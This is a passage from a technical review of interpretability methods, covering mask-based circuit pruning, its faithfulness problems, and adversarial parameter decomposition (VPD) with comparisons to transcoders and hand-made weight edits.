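Any of these measures becomes less useful as evidence once it has been used in training. Braun and colleagues considered this objection to their own method and weren't persuaded. They think an explanation is better if it accounts for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about adding checks to the training loss. Their method marks which parts of a network's weights matter on a given input. One way to check the result is to keep only those parts and see whether the output stays the same. They report that training on this check makes it trivial to get an almost perfect score without capturing any more of the original network's computation. They therefore leave it out of training and rely mainly on a test against the most damaging ablations they can find.

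The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Output KL is a reasonable objective for finding features that matter for predictions, because it measures almost exactly that. But every available measure of mechanism is a proxy, and gradient masking shows how a replacement could match the original on one of them at a single point while computing something else. A replacement trained to match Jacobians should therefore be tested on something it wasn't trained to match, such as its response to larger disturbances or swaps of single values. Nobody seems to have done this for a transcoder in a language model.

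## The view that the weights should stay fixed and only a mask be learned

Jacobian penalties, bridges and swaps are all meant to constrain a replacement model that has its own weights. Learning a mask avoids a separate set of weights, because the researcher freezes the original network and trains only a set of switches that turn parts of it on or off for a given task. On this view, since the weights can't change, whatever still performs the task with the rest turned off must already have been in the original network.

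The parts a mask keeps are also the original network's own neurons and connections, which means researchers don't have to translate between two models and can test each part in place in the full network. But a mask explains only one task, for which someone must first write a dataset. And if a neuron has several unrelated roles, as superposition predicts, a mask can't separate them, so keeping the neuron for one role keeps the others. Gao and colleagues therefore trained weight-sparse transformers first and pruned them afterwards.

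### How training sets a mask

In their method each switch controls one node. A node is a single neuron, a number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, or a channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values. (A head compares the query at one position with the keys at earlier positions to determine where it reads, and it reads the values there.) The nodes that stay on and the weights between them form the circuit.

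Every node has one trainable number $\tau_i$, and a hard threshold $H$ turns it into a switch that is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\tilde x_i = H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i.$$

A node that is on keeps its activation $x_i$. A node that is off gets its average activation $\bar x_i$ over the pretraining data. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position. Training then lowers a joint loss

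$$L = L_\text{task} + \lambda k,$$

where $L_\text{task}$ is the cross-entropy on the task and $k$ is the number of nodes still on.

The threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent usually gets no signal for adjusting $\tau_i$. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. They apply the hard threshold when running the network forwards, but compute gradients as if it were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. At its standard width, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at $\tau_i=0$ and still about 0.20 at $\tau_i=-1$. Gao and colleagues also keep every $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, so a deleted node still receives a usable gradient and can be restored if the task requires it.

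All nodes start slightly above the threshold. At each step, the method runs a batch of task prompts through the masked network, computes the joint loss and adjusts the $\tau_i$. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the starting point for tuning, it keeps a node roughly when deleting that node would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001. A search then finds the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of 86%.

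Pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the final scores, though they are unsure whether this is principled. They also tune the settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, so the final circuit has been selected from many attempts for being small and able to do the task.

### Smaller circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each a choice between two continuations, and pruned two models with the same pretraining loss, one sparse and one dense. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single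 ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Setting every node outside a circuit to its average left the task loss at its target, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. Deleting only the circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuit is also necessary.

Two ablation tests are limited evidence, but the bracket-counting circuit also led to a second correct prediction, besides the one about long lists. The prediction was that a few unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and make a flat list look nested, and the full model did close such a list with two brackets.

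Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value it normally has, not just its average. They think the weaker test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unusual states should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for a circuit someone proposed in advance, but a mask is trained by searching for low loss, and that search can find the rare combinations of deletions that help.

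### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on small language models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but four checks cast doubt on whether they described the original models.

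The first was a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There is no reason a model would have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed around 10 nodes for a similar loss. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, and the circuit may well reuse gender information that the model really computes. But 30 nodes is still very few, and pruning created the last step, from gender to "is" or "when".

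Second, a pruned circuit could lack an attention pattern that the original relied on. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head, which attends strongly to the name in the full model. The circuit kept none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes activate strongly on names and hardly at all elsewhere, so an average over the sentence carries the name's gender. Anyone studying the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

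Third, some nodes had a different role after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the original and negative on female names in the circuit. This could happen without any change to a weight. Suppose a node adds two inputs, one that is +1 for any name and one that is −1 for a female name. The node is then 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If the mask deletes the first input, the node becomes 0 for male names and −1 for female ones. In the circuit, another node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name, though in the original its activation there didn't depend on that name. A third node distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

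The fourth check tested generalisation. In the task with two names, the pronoun should match the first name. The pruning data contained only sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed with the wrong rule, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model, with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying mainly on the wrong rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, as the wrong rule would.

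The original model may contain a bit of both rules, which would explain why it did slightly worse on same-gender sentences, and a defender of masks could argue that the data didn't distinguish the two. Even so, a circuit that implements only the minor rule gives a false account of the model. Runs with the same settings also gave circuits that behaved in completely different ways on new sentences.

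These results don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because the replication replaced deleted nodes with zero instead of their average value. The researcher chose zero early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later came to think that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes.

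### The layer-norm loophole

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it and again before the final prediction, so that its overall size stays about the same. Because of this step, called layer normalisation, pruning can make a few nodes appear to do the work of many. Suppose the final stream has length 20 and twenty nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer. Their total is 4, which becomes a signal of 0.2 after division by 20. Now suppose pruning keeps only two of these nodes and also shrinks the stream to length 2. The two nodes contribute 0.4, so the signal after rescaling is again 0.2.

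In the replication, the final stream did shrink after pruning. To keep the pruned model from scaling the smaller stream back up, the researcher recorded the original model's scaling factors on each batch and used them in the pruned model. With those factors, the two nodes in the example would produce a signal of only 0.02. As expected, circuits became much larger at a given loss.

The effect on faithfulness was mixed. In the model with a stream of 3,072 numbers, circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences. In a smaller model with 1,024, they generalised worse, which surprised the researcher. All 100 runs for each model used settings tuned in a single search, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference. Gao and colleagues rescale the final scores, which looks like a milder version of the same loophole because it can also amplify a weak signal after most of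 its sources are gone.

### Masks over random weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. The masked network reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, and 65.4% on small colour photographs. A version that gave all weights the same size and rescaled them scored 98.0% on the digits, slightly higher than the same network with trained weights.

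Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, tested this on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave each random weight a trainable score and kept the top-scoring 30% in each layer. A masked network of 20.6 million untrained weights classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a standard trained network with 21.8 million. So the replication describes this earlier work correctly. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applied the idea to translation, using a different mask for each layer over one shared set of random weights.

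For transformers, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* that a wide enough random attention layer almost certainly contains, under some mask, a close approximation of any attention layer with the same input size. This works because, where two matrices act in succession, each entry of their product is a sum of many terms, and the masks choose which terms to include. Twenty terms allow about a million different sums, so one is likely to lie very close to the target. Each halving of the permitted error therefore needs only a fixed amount of extra width. A mask over a single random matrix would not be enough, because it can only keep each entry or set it to zero. The result extends to whole transformers, provided they have no normalisation layers.

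Whatever remains after masking must have been in the original network, but this is weak evidence that the original used it. A wide random network contains almost any computation in this sense, and the mask selects which one remains. Even a small circuit leaves many choices, since there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000.

One reader of the replication objected that if you search enough scraps of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but that this is no reason to doubt what an actual screw is for. The objection is fair, and it suggests pruning a random network too, as a control, and measuring how much better the trained one does.

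Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, ran this control on two speech models. These are their test accuracies for one of them, Wav2Vec 2.0:

| Task | Full model | Masked model | Masked random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (15 kinds) | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Consonants (24 kinds) | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Spoken keywords | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
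| Emotions (4 kinds) | 59.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Fake speech | 92% | 88.7% | 89% |

The masks usually did better on the trained model, commonly by about 10 percentage points and at most by about 25, so they do capture something learned in training. For fake speech there was no gap. A more worrying result is that, on vowels, the circuit beat the full network it came from by 30 points, so it can hardly describe how that network recognises vowels. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning a mask partly works like fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues had already argued that masking is a form of training.

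### Contributions that cancel

The replication's author blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training, and the results have little bearing on the training. The author proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Finding such a measure is hard. One candidate was the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit includes, with importance measured by the damage from deleting each node alone. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes often had dense activations with no clear meaning and may only have kept the network in its normal range, as a constant would.

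Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and offered a diagnosis. In a large network, a mask can delete parts that matter a great deal, as long as their effects cancel. Suppose that four nodes contribute to a score:

$$4+3-3-2=2.$$

Deleting the middle two together gives $4-2=2$, so a mask can drop both without changing the score, leaving a circuit of two nodes. But each deleted node does affect the score, since removing only the $+3$ gives −1 and removing only the $-3$ gives 5. In a real network, the cancellation has to hold on every prompt in the task, which is much easier when the prompts all follow one template.

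Bushnaq proposes deleting random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, instead of deleting all of it at once. If the middle two nodes don't matter, as the circuit implies, deleting either, both or neither should leave the score unchanged. But the four possible scores are 2, −1, 5 and 2, so the average squared error is 4.5 instead of zero. Only a mask that keeps both nodes brings the error back to zero. A harsher version uses the most damaging subset, which here has a squared error of 9.

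Bushnaq adds that this removes the need to freeze the scaling factors, presumably because a mask that relies on the stream shrinking could fail when many of the other nodes are still on. An adversary that could pick a new subset for every input could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit, so Bushnaq makes it choose one scheme for a whole batch. Bushnaq and colleagues already train their own decompositions against such masks, but nobody seems to have rerun the replication's tests with masks trained this way.

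### Requiring the leftover network to fail

Another way to constrain a mask is to look at what it throws away. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which trains masks over weights and over the connections between components. Its loss has three terms:

$$L=L_\text{faith}+\lambda_c L_\text{complete}+\lambda_s L_\text{sparse}.$$

The first asks the circuit to give the same answers as the full model, and the last keeps it small. The middle term concerns the leftover network, which has everything the mask $m$ removed and nothing it kept:

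$$L_\text{complete}=-\sum_x\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_{1-m}(y_j\mid x).$$

This is smallest when the leftover network gives all $K$ possible answers the same probability. With two answers, it is 0.69 per prompt for an even split and 1.20 when the leftover network gives one answer a probability of 90%.

Yu and colleagues tried learning a mask over fixed weights on indirect object identification, a standard test in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a drink to". Their circuit kept about 2% of the weights and 2% of the connections, and it always preferred the right name. With the circuit removed, the rest of the network was right 49.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

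They set deleted connections to zero for a good reason. Many earlier methods replace a deleted activation with its value on a similar prompt. On this task, these substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, so a "deleted" connection could still carry most of its information. When they ran an earlier method's circuit with true zeros, its accuracy was 51.6%. In the replication, however, zeroing produced the suspiciously small circuits. Zeros prevent information from leaking through deleted parts, but they also push the network further from its normal state, which gives a mask more to exploit.

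A completeness loss also fails to detect cancellation. In the example above, the leftover nodes are $+3$ and $-3$, which sum to zero, so the leftover network shows no preference and passes.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a more general weakness. They kept DiscoGP's completeness loss and added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. On the same Mary-and-John task, this gave two circuits that were each right every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, compared with about 46 for random choices of that size. The leftover networks scored 46.2% and 45.8%, so both circuits pass as complete.

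The network left over from the first circuit fails even though it contains nearly all of the second. The second circuit must either need some of the 96 shared connections or work only when the rest of the network is off. Either way, the leftover network's failure doesn't show that the mask has found everything relevant. Over 20 runs, the circuits shared 20 connections when found using random starts alone, and 11 when found with the penalty.

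Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many distinct mechanisms for the task, which share few connections and are all active in normal use. The experiments on random weights suggest another reading, that the search assembles a new circuit each time from whatever is available. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle which reading is right, but they make it hard to call any one of these circuits the model's mechanism.

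A stricter loss may help narrow the choice of mask. Chen and colleagues also ran a different mask method with two losses. When the circuit only had to get the task right, the least similar pair of runs overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure rose to 34%. They regard this stability as only apparent, because the stricter loss also retains connections unrelated to the task. Yu and colleagues reject matching all the probabilities for much the same reason, while *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) includes both a KL term and a task term in its loss. The extra connections are unwanted in a small circuit for one task, but they are less of a problem in a faithful replacement, since a loss that fixes more of the original's behaviour leaves less room for the mask to create a mechanism the original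 doesn't use.

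## The view that the original weights should be split into parts that sum to them

Parameter decomposition leaves the original weights unchanged, as a mask does, but it learns its own units instead of using the architecture's neurons and connections. It splits each weight matrix into simple parts that sum to it and identifies which parts the network needs at each position in a text. Switching any of these parts on or off gives another set of weights for the same architecture, so the replacement always has the same functional form as the original, unlike a transcoder.

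### Two earlier methods

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest accurate description of a network. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but it is long, and a single neuron can have several meanings. They proposed treating all the weights as one long vector and writing it as a sum of other vectors, each a candidate mechanism. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some direction in the space of weights should hold that fact, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Deleting that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

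Their method estimated from gradients how much each vector contributed to an output, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the output. In some cases they also trained internal activations to match the original network's, because the kept vectors could otherwise give the right output through a different computation. The method found the known mechanisms in three toy networks. But each vector took as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings.

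In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these vectors with rank-one matrices, which take far less memory. They also trained a small function for each matrix, rather than relying on gradients, to predict whether the network needed it. They tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary matrices. This worked on toy networks where the first method had failed, but on language models the random tests missed serious faults. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging removals.

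### Subcomponents, the remainder and the masks

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W^l=\sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l.$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the layer's input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ multiplied by the result. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and the remainder always sum exactly to the original matrix.

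The exact sum means little by itself, because it holds for any subcomponents, even random ones. The split becomes a claim about the network only when it also specifies which subcomponents matter on a given input. VPD gives each one a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay fully on. One with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same. The permitted masks are

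$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1,$$

so an importance of 0.4 permits any mask from 0.4 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0. At each position, the masked network uses the weights

$$W'^l=\sum_c m_c^l\,u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top+m_\Delta^l\,\Delta^l,$$

and setting every $r$ to 1 restores the original.

A separate transformer, trained together with the subcomponents, predicts the importances. It takes as input the activations that enter all the decomposed matrices, and unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model has. Since it is as opaque as any other transformer, its predictions are trustworthy only as far as ablations confirm them.

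### Why every subset has to work

VPD requires the right output from every set of subcomponents that includes the important ones. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake split that passes an easier but weaker test, which checks the output only when all the unimportant subcomponents are switched off at once. The fake split has an invented part for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as important only there. A final part, never marked as important, makes the parts sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network.

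A small matrix shows how the stricter test exposes the trick. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ordinary split has two parts, one for each input, and $x$ needs both. Now add a special part for $x$,

$$P_x=5xx^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&2.4\\2.4&3.2\end{pmatrix},$$

which also turns $x$ into $(3,4)$. If only this part counts as important on $x$, the number of important parts falls from two to one. The remainder has to be $-P_x$ to keep the sum equal to $W$. These are some of the outputs that the permitted masks give:

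| On, besides the special part | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) |
| First ordinary part | (6, 4) |
| Both ordinary parts | (6, 8) |
| Remainder | (0, 0) |
| Both ordinary parts and the remainder | (3, 4) |

The weaker test checks only the first row. With random masks on the other three parts, the average squared error is about 4.2, and the worst masks give 25. Marking the ordinary parts as important too wouldn't help, because the output would still be $(6,8)$ whenever the remainder was off.

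The stricter test still doesn't determine a unique split. With $y=(-0.8,0.6)$, the parts $5xx^\top$ and $5yy^\top$ also sum to $W$, and only the first contributes to the output on $x$ because $y$ is perpendicular to $x$. If the data contained many copies of $x$, training could legitimately produce this split. But two dimensions have room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a split with a separate part for each of a thousand inputs would fail.

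The same requirement rules out deleting parts whose effects happen to cancel, which made some of the masks in the previous section misleading. It also allows researchers to combine explanations. If the set $S_1$ is enough for one input and $S_2$ for another, their union has to work for both:

$$f(x_1;S_1)\approx f(x_1;S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2;S_2)\approx f(x_2;S_1\cup S_2).$$

An example from the language model shows how much the weaker test can miss. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895 when all the others are off. They have a simple interpretation, in which one path carries the gender of "princess" forward and another recognises a verb that can take an object. But when an adversary chose the masks for the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept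 150 subcomponents. The six can promote "her", but they don't counteract the parts of the network that promote other words.

The adversarial test also agreed with an intervention on the original model. After "< u , v", the original model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant subcomponents from one attention layer's output matrix lowered this to 0.015. In the pruned account of the prediction, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but left it at about 1 when all the unimportant subcomponents were turned off. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which announced the work, concludes that most other methods of finding subnetworks may give unfaithful results, since few of them use an adversary.

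### The five losses

Two of the five loss terms test the masks. They use the KL divergence between the original's predictions and the masked network's, averaged over the $B$ texts in a batch:

$$L_\text{random}=\frac1B\sum_b D_\text{KL}\big(f(x_b;W)\,\Vert\,f(x_b;W'(r))\big),\qquad r\sim U(0,1),$$

$$L_\text{adv}=\max_r\;\frac1B\sum_b D_\text{KL}\big(f(x_b;W)\,\Vert\,f(x_b;W'(r))\big).$$

With thousands of subcomponents, random masks test typical combinations but seldom find the worst one. For the second term, an adversary adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to maximize the divergence. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the adversary makes three updates per training step and carries its masks over to the next batch.

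The third term keeps importances low, since otherwise training could declare every subcomponent important and leave the adversary nothing to change:

$$L_\text{imp}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\lvert g_{b,t,c}^l\rvert^p.$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions in a text. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at first but about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty gets closer to a count of active subcomponents. The penalty's coefficient needs careful tuning, because setting it too high ruins the reconstruction and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active.

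The fourth term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs:

$$L_\text{freq}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\lvert g_{b,t,c}^l\rvert^p\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}\lvert g_{b',t',c}^l\rvert^p\Big).$$

Suppose one subcomponent is fully important at 512 positions in a batch, half of them for one job and half for another. Splitting it into two, one for each job, leaves $L_\text{imp}$ unchanged. But the total contribution to $L_\text{freq}$, before division by $BT$, falls from $512\log_2 513\approx4609$ to $2\times256\log_2 257\approx4099$, so adding $L_\text{freq}$ creates an incentive to split the subcomponent.

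The last term shrinks the remainder, where $N$ is the number of decomposed weights:

$$L_\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{l,i,j}(\Delta_{ij}^l)^2.$$

In principle the masks already make the remainder unnecessary, but the reconstruction is imperfect, and a remainder of any rank could hide a lot of computation.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their model with 67 million weights, of which about 28 million are in the attention and MLP layers. They gave the 24 matrices in those layers 38,912 subcomponents. After training, about 10,000 were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 were active at each position.

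They measured how well the rewritten model predicts text under several kinds of mask, always without the remainder. They report the loss and the share of pretraining compute recovered, which is the fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
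| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together the subcomponents reproduce the model almost perfectly, but a model made of just the 205 that count as active on a typical token predicts only about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. That compares well with an earlier result, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features left it predicting as well as it had after 10% of its training. The comparison is loose because the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

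VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder features on an intruder test of interpretability, provided that the test ignored importances below 0.1. In this test, a language model sees several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Unlike transcoders, VPD also decomposes attention layers. One key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and most query and key subcomponents spread their weights over several heads.

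Increasing the decomposition's capacity hardly changed the number of subcomponents in use. The researchers trained four versions, with half, one, two and four times the standard capacity, and counted the subcomponents that activated at least once in a million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to their size. The every-subset rule predicts the stable count, because narrow copies of a subcomponent would add to each other's outputs whenever the masks left several on.

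A direct check for splitting is harder to interpret. In a small set of per-layer transcoders, 57% of features matched more than one feature in a larger set, while only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents did. Some of that difference may arise because different VPD runs resemble each other less. Between VPD runs that differed only in random seed, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in both their read and write directions, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That is possible, but it would make any single subcomponent a less certain discovery.

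### Comparisons with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the model's loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active weights. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had trained on the outputs of each layer.

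They therefore also trained transcoders on the final predictions, in the three ways described earlier, and tested each kind in all three conditions. For per-layer transcoders, these are the increases in loss:

| Replacement | Tested as it was trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on the original's activations |
| Trained on the original's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
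| Trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer does better once the transcoders are trained with the same objective, and the best transcoders beat VPD in the condition they were trained for. Outside that condition they do much worse, as did the cross-layer transcoders. Faithful layers should do about equally well in all three conditions. Evidently, the transcoders trained with earlier errors learned to compensate for those errors instead of copying the original layers.

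VPD's stability is good evidence in its favour, but the test wasn't entirely neutral. VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices, so it had already covered something like all three conditions. The result also counts mainly against transcoders trained on final predictions, because the second comparison didn't include the more usual kind, which are trained to match each layer.

### How much robustness to demand

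VPD falls well short of its own criterion. The researchers gave a new adversary more and more steps to find damaging masks for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents:

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masks found after 160 steps produce a higher divergence because they make the model assign high probability to wrong tokens.

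Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that perfect robustness is the right goal. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still add a little noise. Suppose 400 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01 from a value at random. These contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.2. If an adversary removes only the negative contributions, about 200 positive ones remain, and the total becomes about 2. To be robust to this attack, a decomposition would have to count all 400 circuits as important, although the network is hardly using them.

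This is why the adversary in the evaluation must use the same masks for a whole batch. That restriction already applied to the results in the table above, with 128 texts per batch, so noise seems unlikely to explain the whole failure. The researchers think much greater robustness is achievable.

They suggest judging how much is enough by which ablations someone would actually perform. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect the rest to work as before. Such a choice is very unlikely to match a set of masks that an optimiser needed 160 steps to find. If it did, and only a few texts were affected, the harm would be small. On this view, a description that leaves out the idle circuits is mostly faithful, and its brevity justifies the rare exceptions.

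This standard makes sense for editing, where researchers can list the likely ablations in advance. It is less reassuring when they combine explanations of many inputs into an account of the whole network, because each combination switches on a different set of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness that requires.

### Subcomponents that mix roles

A rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. If two mechanisms read from different directions, $a$ and $b$, but write to the same direction $u$, their sum is

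$$ua^\top+ub^\top=u(a+b)^\top,$$

which is also rank-one. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its dot product with the input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The frequency penalty encourages training to separate such pairs, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice. Circuits that are active at every position are harder still, because separating them doesn't lower the penalty.

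A mechanism that needs several dimensions or layers has to be spread over many subcomponents, which someone must then group together. VPD includes a method that groups subcomponents based on which ones matter at the same positions, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as an attention query and the earlier key it matches. Even a correct grouping would show only which weights matter, not how the neurons' nonlinear functions combine their effects.

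### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has been understood correctly, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it predicts "o" after a colon or semicolon in an emoticon but not elsewhere. They found six subcomponents in the third block's MLP that were active almost only on the first characters of emoticons. They chose one and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of "o":

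$$W'=W-\Big(u_c+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)v_c^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the output direction for "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's dot product with the input is negative when it is active.

The edit worked as intended. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable matrix to frozen weights. When trained on ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but more on other text. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The hand edit is therefore not the best way to change the model if labelled data are available. It is still a useful test of the decomposition, but the test was favourable because the researchers picked a task for which they had already seen specialised subcomponents.

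In *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* (2026), a researcher at Goodfire, where much of the work on VPD took place, tried a harder edit, destroying the same model's German while preserving its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents related to German, which often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. Automatic labels described most of these subcomponents as dealing with foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone.

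Rescaling just that subcomponent reduced the model's German performance to chance after training on as few as four German tokens, while LoRA needed 32. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. French and Spanish stayed almost intact, although nothing in the training objective protected them. Italian got worse, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent had been mislabeled as purely German. LoRA applied only to the matrix containing this subcomponent still damaged all three other languages, so the benefit didn't come only from editing the right matrix. The decomposition and its labels had already drawn on plenty of German text, so the four-token figure understates how much German data the method used.

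### Larger models

The researchers who announced VPD called parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. So far the evidence for this is mixed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen kind of text. On that text, an adversary can switch off the remainder of the weights, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's behavior without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on and holds everything else. Training on the chosen text alone isn't enough, because it leaves the subcomponents free to do anything in directions that this text never uses.

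They first decomposed the 67-million-weight model for CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

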